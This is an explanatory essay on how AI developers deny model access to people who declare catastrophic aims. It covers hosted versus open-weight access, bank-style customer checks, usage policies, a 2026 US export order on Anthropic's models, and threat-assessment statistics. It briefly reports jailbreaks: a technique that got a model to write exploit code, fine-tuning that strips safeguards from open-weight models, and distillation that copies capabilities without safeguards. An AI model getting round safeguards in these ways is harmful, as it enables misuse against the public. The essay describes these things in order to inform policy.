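# Customer checks and denial of AI access to people who declare catastrophic aims

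## What access to a model is, and how it can be denied

An AI developer denies access when it refuses to let a person or organisation use a model, or stops letting them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable models and offer them to hundreds of millions of people. Each company denies access to some people, sometimes for lesser offences such as using a stolen credit card. The most serious reason is catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause mass death or comparable damage, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. If a customer declares such an aim, the developer has to decide whether to keep serving them.

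*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to keep would-be attackers away from dangerous capabilities. The company would train the model to decline harmful requests, monitor how people use it, restrict the riskiest models to vetted users and protect the model from theft. How much of this a developer can do depends on whether the customer only uses the model or holds a copy of it.

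### Using a model and holding one

A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers learned during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Most customers have only API access, which means they send requests through an account and receive the answers, while the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud provider runs. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, but "API access" here also covers chat websites and apps, where the weights also stay on the server. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and their models are then said to have open weights.

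Developers offer different degrees of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of plain API access. With OpenAI's GPT-5, customers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, while OpenAI keeps the weights. Users can download the weights of Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. A few developers also release the training data and code. One company can offer several of these kinds of access at once, and *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) calls the whole arrangement an "access regime". For example, a company might give the weights to a government safety institute, let trusted researchers fine-tune the model, and offer the public a chat window.

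A developer that hosts its own model can watch for abuse and investigate it, slow a customer's use, improve the safeguards, cut a customer off or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Whoever downloads the model can also remove its safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove them. One modified copy can then spread to many other users, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, although running and retraining the largest models still takes enough expertise that the risk lies mostly with well-resourced groups.

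Developers still have reasons to publish model weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five properties unique to open weights. Two are losses of control, because the developer can neither withdraw access nor monitor use. The other three (wider access, easier customisation, and the ability to run the model on one's own machine) are why people want open weights. Researchers can repeat each other's experiments on them, and a hospital can keep its patients' data on its own premises.

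A licence does not restore a developer's control over who uses an open-weight model. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites allegations that military users adopted them anyway. The same paper suggests a middle option for the most dangerous models, in which only credentialed researchers could download them. The developer could then choose the first recipients carefully, but still could not take back their copies.

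In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane argued that developers should ask how to structure people's access to AI technology, rather than what to publish and what to conceal. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) applied the idea to AI tools for biology. It noted that cloud hosting lets the developer check a customer's legitimacy beforehand and revoke access if the use becomes worrying, but that small non-commercial developers may not be able to pay for the hosting.

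Even the developer of a hosted model cannot always see who is using it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people who reach its Claude models through cloud providers, resellers and other companies' products. In these cases one party holds the account and another uses the model, and closing the account could cut off everyone who uses the account holder's product.

### From a refused request to withheld weights

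Denial comes in degrees. The mildest is a model refusal, in which the model or a filter declines one request and the user keeps the account. Strictly speaking, this is not a denial of access. A refusal is also weak evidence about the user. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it set the classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that after an update later that month, a blocked user would get a notice and an answer from an older model. The company's policy accordingly states that a block is not in itself a sign of a violation.

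One step up, the developer keeps the customer on a lower tier. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Everyone else could use the model through Fable 5, but without all of its capabilities. Most people are on the lower tier by default, without anyone having judged them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also allow the company to remove a customer from a vetted programme. Shah and colleagues suggest a related step, restricting users who often set off the safety monitors.

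Suspension stops the account for a time, and a ban closes it. Anthropic reserves the right to warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user whom it suspects of a violation, which is a low threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That figure covers every kind of breach, including use from unsupported countries, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of the users had threatened anyone. Anthropic also forbids banned users to open a new account or borrow someone else's, but it can enforce this only if it recognises them when they return.

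A developer can exclude a whole organisation or country. Anthropic, for example, prohibits use outside a list of supported regions. A government can also impose an exclusion. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the country and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A company can exclude a group only as precisely as it can identify its members, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to cooperate on security.

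The strictest way to deny access is to withhold the model's weights. Unlike the milder measures, this applies to everyone outside the company. The milder measures all depend on it, because if the weights have been published, a customer banned from the developer's servers can download the model and keep using it.

### What developers have taken from banks

Banks had to work out whom to serve long before AI companies did. Their procedure goes by the name know-your-customer, or KYC (know-your-business, or KYB, where the customer is an organisation). The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, whose rule on customer checks appears with its explanatory notes in CFATF's *Recommendation 10*. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026) turns the standards into guidance for banks.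 The work runs roughly as follows:

1. Identify the customer. The bank checks the name against reliable, independent documents such as a passport. If the customer is a company, the bank finds the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. It also screens customers against lists of sanctioned people and suspected terrorists.
2. Assess the risk. The bank asks what the account is for and looks at the customer's occupation, country and source of money. From this it builds a profile of what normal activity would look like.
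3. Look harder at risky customers. The bank may ask where the funds came from, or require a senior manager to approve the relationship. Low-risk customers get a lighter check.
4. Monitor. The bank compares transactions with the profile and looks into those that don't fit.
5. Report. If the bank suspects money laundering or the financing of terrorism, it files a report with the state's financial intelligence unit, and it must not tell the customer.

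A bank that cannot complete the checks should not open the account, or should close it if it is already open. The Basel Committee also warns banks not to be so strict that they shut out the general public, and poor people in particular.

AI developers have adopted some of these steps more fully than others, monitoring most of all. Anthropic screens requests automatically, and it began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. The closer checks on risky customers have a counterpart in programmes where security researchers and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards. Developers have done less to identify their customers, as the June order showed, whereas a bank would normally establish who its customers were before letting them do anything.

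Banks and AI developers differ most in their reporting duties. Law or another enforceable rule requires a bank to report mere suspicion to a public office set up to receive such reports. OpenAI set its own threshold. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations* quotes a blog post in which the company said it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Developers also have different evidence to work with. A bank can see that a payment is ten times the usual size, whereas a developer mostly has text and has to work out what the writer meant.

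### Who someone is, whom they belong to, what they say and what they do

Tomas Marek, an invented customer, is 31, lives in Leeds and holds a Slovak passport. He belongs to an online group whose members want industrial civilisation to collapse. One night he tells a chatbot that he is going to poison a city's drinking water. Over the next fortnight he asks it for code to break into a waterworks' control system, and when the developer suspends his account he opens another under a false name.

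A developer could react to any of this, but on different grounds. If it turned Marek away over his passport, it would be reacting to his identity, as the US government did when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5. If it acted on his membership of the group, the ground would be affiliation. His remark about the water is a statement, and the request for code and the second account are conduct. The developer could learn his identity and affiliation from a form or a database before he used the model, but it would have to monitor his conversations to learn what he says and does there.

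Written rules tend to focus on conduct. Anthropic says its policy is about how people use its products. The section on extremism prohibits inciting violence and giving material support to violent groups, but does not list membership itself. With actual bans, it is often harder to tell whether the reason was what users did or who they were. In October 2025, OpenAI closed several accounts that it suspected of links to Chinese government entities. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Bans China-Linked ChatGPT Accounts Over Suspected Surveillance Misuse*, the users had asked for help planning tools to monitor social media and, in one case, to track the movements of Uyghurs. OpenAI cited a breach of its rules, so conduct was the official ground. It is hard for outsiders to know whether OpenAI would have noticed or banned a private marketing firm that made the same request.

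With a chatbot, statements and conduct are also hard to tell apart, because the user only types. A workable test is whether an answer would help the user cause the harm. Marek's request for code meets that test even if he never mentions the water, but his announcement doesn't, because it asks for nothing that would help him.

### Declared intent

Declared intent here means a person's own statement, to the developer, the model or the public, that they intend to cause catastrophic harm. A neighbour's suspicion does not count, and neither does an inference from the company the person keeps. The person must also say that they will cause the harm themselves. Much alarming talk does not meet this second condition, and four things Marek might have written show the difference.

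Someone who writes "I am going to poison the water" has declared intent, even without giving details. If he also named the waterworks, the date and the way in, he would be describing a plan, which is the fullest form of declared intent. Writing that he wished everyone in the city were dead would not declare intent, because he would not be committing to cause their deaths. Nor would arguing that the planet would be better off without people, which is an opinion that a person can defend in a philosophy seminar and never act on. Jokes and fiction don't declare intent either, so a promise to wipe out humanity by Monday because a train was late doesn't count, and neither does a villain's speech in a novel.

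These can look identical in writing, and a reviewer who sees only the text has to guess which one it is. Two recent cases, neither of them on a catastrophic scale, show companies making this distinction. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Canadian police later accused the user of killing eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI staff had debated whether to call the police, but the company decided against it because it saw no credible or imminent planning (Seal, 2026, *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack*).

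Anthropic made the opposite decision in Florida, where a woman had been using Claude as a diary. The company's systems flagged one entry, and a human reviewer judged it a credible threat and told the police, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. She is now charged with making a written threat, under a statute that applies only when another person may view the message.

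## The grounds developers give for denying access

A company that closes Marek's account needs a ground for doing so in its contract with him. Developers set out these grounds in a usage policy, which lists what people may not do with the models, and in terms of service, which state who may have an account and when the company may close it. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) applies from 20 November 2026. Anthropic's new version took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the policy.

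Usage policies also influence how developers train their models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that developers often remove training data related to requests that their policies forbid. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, to make forbidden output less likely. Meta named terrorism as one of the dangers it wanted to reduce this way in its Llama 2 model. The model is therefore likely to refuse someone who breaks a usage policy well before the developer bans them.

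### What the policies forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid much the same things, though Anthropic goes into more detail.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Developing, buying or using weapons of any kind, conventional ones included | Designing, making or testing weapons; writing targeting software; arming drones; any work towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including making a pathogen spread more easily |
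| Violent extremism | Terrorism and violence, including violence out of hatred for a group | Inciting, promoting or facilitating extremism; material support for people or groups associated with it |
| Threats | Threats, intimidation and harassment | Promoting or facilitating violence or intimidation against people, animals or property |
| Sabotage | Destroying or breaking into someone else's systems or property | Disrupting power, water, telecommunications or emergency services; unauthorised access to computers; malware |

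Marek's request for code to break into a waterworks would breach OpenAI's rule against compromising other people's systems. It would breach two of Anthropic's rules, one against attacking infrastructure, which explicitly includes water treatment, and another against breaking into computers. OpenAI's shorter wording leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it, but this hardly matters in such a plain case.

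Knowing who the user is matters more when the same request could come from an attacker or from someone doing their job. Anthropic lets people look for weaknesses in a computer system if they own it or have the owner's permission. Two users could therefore send the same words, one breaking the policy and the other not, and the conversation alone might not show which. Vetted access exists largely for this kind of dual-use work.

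Anthropic may sign contracts with government customers that adapt its restrictions to their public mission, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners case by case, and each covers only the use and conditions the company has approved.

### Whether a declared aim is enough for a ban

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists declaring an intention to cause harm as a separate offence. If Marek typed only "I am going to poison the water", OpenAI could try to treat the sentence as a threat, but a threat is ordinarily meant to reach the people it is about, and Marek has told only a chatbot. The sentence also fits Anthropic's rule poorly, because an announcement alone neither promotes nor facilitates an attack.

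OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a somewhat different trigger. OpenAI commits to act, which can include revoking access, when it detects someone attempting to use its tools "to potentially plan or carry out violence". This still refers to an attempt to use the tools, but "potentially" gives reviewers a lot of discretion. For example, OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account without having seen any credible or imminent planning.

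A declared aim can also change how a company reads everything else a user writes. A chemistry student might ask how much chlorine a water plant adds, but the same question is alarming from someone who has just announced a plan to poison people. Anthropic can act on suspicion of a violation alone, so the announcement could give it grounds to act even if the later question looked harmless. According to ConductAtlas, the November revision added a warning, which is milder than a ban, to the measures the company may take.

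The companies can deny access without proving a violation. OpenAI may withhold access where it "reasonably believe[s] it necessary" to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibits conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it or a third party to any type of harm, including harm to reputation. Anthropic can also end a paid subscription for any other reason, but it must then refund the unused part if the user bought it through its website.

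These clauses would also cover a statement made outside the chatbot. Suppose Marek announced his plan on a public forum and used the chatbot only to fill in his tax return. Either company could still close his account, even though he had not put the model to any forbidden use. A company may therefore ban someone for a declared aim alone, but no published rule requires it to. This lets a company act on a frightening message without first finding a clause that fits. It also means that users who write something dark, and outsiders, can learn little from the policies about whether such users lose their accounts.

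Anthropic's business customers have more protection against this discretion than its consumers do. Anthropic can suspend or close a consumer's account without notice or a refund if it believes that the person has breached the terms. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic must describe a serious breach and give the business 30 days to fix it before ending the contract. It must also give 30 days' notice to end the contract without a breach. However, it can suspend a business immediately if it reasonably believes that the business or one of its users is breaking the rules, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users appeal.

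### Stated purpose and identity

Developers sometimes ask what a customer wants the model for before granting access, and can deny access because of the stated purpose. OpenAI prohibits use for national security, intelligence or law enforcement without its review and approval. When it considers an exception to its rules, it looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply.

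OpenAI used to review purposes much more widely. Developers who built a product on its models had to submit it for review, and until October 2022 they had to wait for approval. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring. The 2026 revision provides for prior approval of government security work and of intermediaries, which are platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. The obvious worry with intermediaries is that OpenAI's customer is not the person using the model.

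A customer's stated purpose is a weak ground for denying dangerous people access, because they can lie about it. It works better as a condition that the developer can enforce later. If a customer gets permission to test a bank's computers and then starts probing a hospital's, the developer can compare that conduct with what the customer promised.

Identity plays a smaller part in the published grounds. Consumers must be at least 18 to use Anthropic's services, or older where local law requires it, and they must give correct account information. Business customers must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the models. A business that refused would breach its contract and give Anthropic a ground for suspending it. This duty covers every business customer, even those using weak models, but it applies only when Anthropic makes a request.

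Companies' safety frameworks are published commitments to add protections as models become more dangerous, so they focus on the model rather than the customer. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* sets out thresholds that determine which security and deployment measures a model requires. The thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover help with producing chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and, in high-stakes settings, misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, the company also assesses nuclear and radiological threats and offensive hacking, among other risks.

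Customer checks are one measure a developer could attach to such a threshold. Google DeepMind's safety plan, for example, includes restricting the riskiest models to vetted users. Such a rule turns away both an unvetted hospital administrator and an unvetted terrorist because the model is too capable to offer to strangers.

### Sanctions, countries and owners

Other grounds are a customer's location or presence on a government list. Anthropic's terms exclude anyone on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which names people and organisations under sanctions. They also exclude anyone on the Commerce Department's Denied Persons List or Entity List, which restrict whom American companies may export to, and forbid access from countries under a US embargo. If Anthropic reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving a business, it can end the contract immediately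 instead of waiting the usual 30 days.

Anthropic handles much of this for consumers through its terms. By accepting them, users affirm that they are not on any such list and are not in an embargoed country. This gives the company a clear ground for closing an account if it learns that the affirmation was false, but it does little to stop a sanctioned person who is willing to lie.

Anthropic also has its own list of supported countries, which leaves out places that American law does not require it to exclude. In September 2025 it extended this policy to cover who owns its customers as well as where they are. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from excluded countries, particularly China, had kept using its models through subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China at the time, according to Free Malaysia Today's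 *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

The rule excludes any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever the organisation operates. This includes organisations "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions", but a smaller stake could also count if it brings control.

Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60 per cent of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a start-up in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Beijing company only 36 per cent of the start-up. But it can outvote the other owners of the Dutch company and, through that company, the other owners of the start-up. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to calculate indirect ownership, but the start-up falls under the rule because the Beijing company controls it.

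The rule depends on where a company's owners are based, not on the nationality of the people involved or the company's conduct. It covers a Toronto subsidiary of a Beijing company, even if every employee is Canadian, but not a Toronto firm owned by a Chinese citizen who lives there. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies find it hard to resist, whatever their staff would prefer. On this argument, a good record does not help a customer, because the danger is what a government might later make it do.

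This is a coherent reason for looking at ownership, but it gives little indication of how large the risk is. The announcement gives no example of a subsidiary that a government had forced to misuse Claude. A rule based on ownership will also exclude many firms that would never interest an intelligence service. Anthropic accepts those exclusions in exchange for a test it can apply to company records without guessing at anyone's motives.

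### Safety grounds and commercial grounds

Anthropic also defended the ownership rule by warning that the excluded companies could use its models to advance their own through distillation (training one model on the answers of another) and then compete with American and allied technology firms. This concern is partly about national security and partly about competition, and many of the terms on copying models reflect both.

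OpenAI's 2026 revision has an unusually detailed ban on copying. Customers may not use its models to write training data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's own, to score or correct that model's answers, or to choose its training data. The ban applies even if someone else does the training. OpenAI gives the safety reason that distillation can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

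The reason is sound but limited. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous but normally refuses to, a copy trained on its scientific answers might gain the knowledge without learning to refuse. But the ban covers only models intended to replace OpenAI's, so its scope follows OpenAI's commercial interest more closely than the danger OpenAI describes. It prohibits a competing model with excellent safeguards but not a small model trained for one dangerous task by someone who doesn't intend to compete, although OpenAI's rules on weapons might well prohibit that.

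Anthropic's commercial terms similarly forbid customers to use the service to build a competing product or train a competing model. Its usage policy also forbids training any AI model on Claude's outputs without permission, even if the model doesn't compete. Unauthorised resale is also a breach. Resale costs Anthropic money and hides the real user, and either could be a reason for the rule.

Other grounds are unrelated to safety. Anthropic can suspend a business that doesn't pay or whose continued access would make the service materially more expensive to provide. It can also close a free consumer account that nobody has used for over a year.

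### The order of 12 June 2026

In all of these cases the company chooses its own grounds, except where it is obeying sanctions law. In June 2026, however, the US government required Anthropic to restrict access by nationality. Three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it by letter that it would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

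According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, "foreign national" covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organisations not incorporated there. Marek, who has a Slovak passport and lives in Leeds, would have been barred whatever he had typed, unlike an American with the same plan for the waterworks. In practice, both lost access when Anthropic shut the models for everyone.

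Lutnick did not say in the letter why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic said that day that it had received only verbal evidence, and that it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that an American company had taken such concerns to senior officials.

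Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order kept foreigners from help they could easily find elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale.

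Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that a government that withdrew models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic still wanted the state to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

### Export control as a ground

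Amazon's technique did not depend on the user's nationality, so an American could presumably have used it as well as anyone else. The government nonetheless used export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad or hand to foreigners. It issued an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence. A worry about the model's safeguards led to a ban on foreigners probably because the law Lutnick used covers exports, and a sale to an American at home is not an export.

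He cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a provision that allows the department to require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, which include China and Russia but not Canada or Slovakia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about those services, but they know of no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreigner.

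It was also unclear whether a foreigner who uses a model has received an export. American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Someone who downloads a model's weights has fairly clearly received the technology, but this was less clear for someone with API access, who never sees the weights or the code.

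In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. Members of Congress have introduced a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not already have that power.

The government's best argument is distillation. A foreign laboratory that asks a model enough questions can use the answers to build a similar one, and Anthropic has complained of Chinese companies doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Yet under the export rules, giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If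 the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing that version an export, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the department objecting to what the order meant for the rest of the industry. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) describes the order as a significant new application of export control powers to advanced AI. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one.

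Whether a government may lawfully deny access by nationality is a separate question. Even if the law clearly allowed the government to control remote access, developers would have little idea when to expect an order, because the letter named two models and set no general standard. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the department could instead publish a control with technical parameters, so that every developer would know which capabilities concern the department.

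### How access returned

Lutnick first restored access to Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models and the version with fewer safeguards. In a second letter, on 26 June, he lifted its licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. Their foreign employees could use it, as could Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the risk of the model being diverted to the wrong people and found the safeguards appropriate. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed unavailable to the public.

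This makes more sense given who was receiving each model. The government could examine a short list of organisations and decide to trust them, including their foreign staff. It could not do that with Fable 5's users, so it had to rely on the safeguards. In effect, the government had replaced nationality with membership of an approved organisation, which is still a kind of affiliation but is closer to what it wanted to know.

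The government lifted the remaining controls on the evening of 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. The model had been withdrawn for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to more partners at home and abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick had written on X that the two sides spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He used the word more loosely than AI researchers, who use it to mean that a system pursues the aims its developers intend.

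By then Anthropic had changed the model's safeguards, training a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

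The company also made four commitments to the government. It would:

- give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before release
- tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- devote staff and computing power to joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic had shut down two models because it could not tell which users were foreign. The models came back even though none of these commitments requires the company to find out its users' nationality. That supports the view that the government used the export rules to get a bypass closed and to gain more influence over future releases, and that foreigners were never its real concern.

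Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun developing a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added capability. A government that accepted such a scale would have a clearer basis for deciding when a flaw justifies withdrawing a model, although it might not want to let the companies do the scoring.

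At least one developer besides Anthropic had customers who depended on the government's approval that month. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, another company released its next models first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Mayer Brown does not name the company, but the date and description fit OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6. The company called the restriction a short-term step towards broader availability within weeks. The government made a request instead of imposing a licence requirement, and did so before the release, so no customers lost a model they were already using. By the company's description, membership of the group depended on trust and not on nationality.

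## What a declared aim says about what someone will do

Anthropic and OpenAI could each close Marek's account over a single sentence about poisoning a city's water. Whether they should depends partly on how likely he is to try it. The closest evidence comes from threat assessment, the practice of investigating people who may be planning an attack. The US Secret Service pioneered this practice to protect presidents and other officials.

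Researchers distinguish a direct threat, made to the target, from leakage, which is telling a third party about an intent to do harm. Marek's message is closer to leakage, because the people who drink the water never see it. Some researchers use the broader term "leaking". According to *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of research on killings by partners, this also covers threats, an interest in earlier attacks and visible preparations. Marek's request for code to break into a waterworks would count as leaking even if he never said what it was for.

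### What attackers said beforehand

The Secret Service studied all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The researchers collected court, police and medical records and interviewed 24 of the 83. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) reports that none of the 43 who carried out an attack had directly threatened the target first. Fewer than a tenth of all 83 had made a direct threat to the target or to the police. But two-thirds had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack, usually to family, friends or colleagues, or in a diary.

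Fein and Vossekuil conclude that dangerous people often don't make threats beforehand, and that people who make threats usually aren't dangerous. Their study supports the first claim better than the second, because it didn't follow people who made threats and then did nothing. They also point out that a prompt response may have stopped many people who did make threats. Anyone the police stopped early enough would be missing from a study of attackers, so direct threats could be a better warning than they appear to be in the study.

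The FBI found more direct threats among active shooters. For *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters*, Silver, Simons and Craun (2018) started with 160 public shootings between 2000 and 2013 and kept the 63 that were not spontaneous and for which they had detailed police files. Of these shooters, 35 (56 per cent) had leaked an intent to commit violence. Forty had a particular target, and 22 of those had threatened or confronted the target beforehand, almost always in person. Only three had done so in writing or electronically. Silver and colleagues find this unsurprising because a written threat tends to bring police and extra security, which someone planning a shooting wants to avoid.

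The 63 cases were not typical of the 160. They involved more deaths on average, and the shooter was more likely to have killed himself. Police may also have had fuller files on shooters who had talked to people, which would raise the leakage figure.

Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, used public sources to study a larger sample of 170 people who carried out shootings between 1966 and 2019 that killed at least four people in a public place. Seventy-nine (46 per cent) had told someone they intended to do harm, but only 35, about a fifth of all the shooters, had mentioned a shooting. The other 44 had talked about violence in general. Some shooters may have said things that never became public, so the true share who told someone could be higher.

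A technology company would not have seen most of this leakage. Of the 79 people who leaked, 52 did so in person and 10 online. They mostly told partners, colleagues, friends and classmates, and only two told the police. Some people now confide in chatbots as they would in a diary, so a developer might see the kind of thing that earlier attackers wrote in private or told a friend, though it is hard to say how often that happens.

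Newer studies use more recent samples but the same basic design. Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, an account by one of the researchers, describes a follow-up to the Secret Service study that covers 56 attacks by 58 people. Hardly any of these attackers wanted fame, which had been one of the motives in the earlier study. *Cumulative and co-occurring strains among mass public shooting perpetrators* covers 175 attackers between 1999 and 2024, but it includes only cases with confirmed leakage or other warning behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate how many attackers give such warnings.

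None of these studies is about people trying to cause a catastrophe. A gunman needs a weapon and a place to use it, whereas someone trying to spread a disease would probably need months of technical work and perhaps helpers. A longer project gives people more opportunities to reveal their plans by accident, but those careless enough to do so may never get far. The leakage rates for shooters are therefore only a rough guide to how often people planning a catastrophe would reveal their aims to a chatbot.

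### Why the figures can't be turned round

All of these researchers started with people who had attacked and looked back at what they had said, so their findings show how likely an attacker is to have declared his aim beforehand. A developer reading Marek's message needs to know how likely he is to attack, given that he has declared his aim. These probabilities can be very different. For example, most people with measles have a fever, but a fever usually has some other cause.

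Silver and colleagues warn against treating the behaviours they list as predictive. For most of these behaviours, including leakage, they had no comparison group of people who never attacked anyone. A case like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had banned the suspect's account months earlier, has the same limitation. It is one more example of an alleged attacker who gave some sign, but it doesn't show how many users wrote similar things and hurt nobody.

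An example with invented rates shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer has 1.2 billion users and 1 in 10 million of them, or 120 people, will attempt a catastrophic attack. If half of them announce it to the chatbot, roughly the rate at which mass shooters reveal their plans beforehand, there will be 60 sincere declarations. If 1 in 100,000 of the other users types the same thing as a joke, in a story or in a moment of rage, there will be another 12,000 declarations.

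The chance that someone who makes a declaration is dangerous is then

60 / (60 + 12,000) ≈ 1 in 200.

In this example, a declaration is strong evidence. Someone who makes one is about 50,000 times more likely than the average user to try to cause a catastrophe, but 199 out of 200 declarations are still false or idle. The chance of an attempt depends heavily on how often harmless people say such things. If 1 in 1,000 of them did, it would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000.

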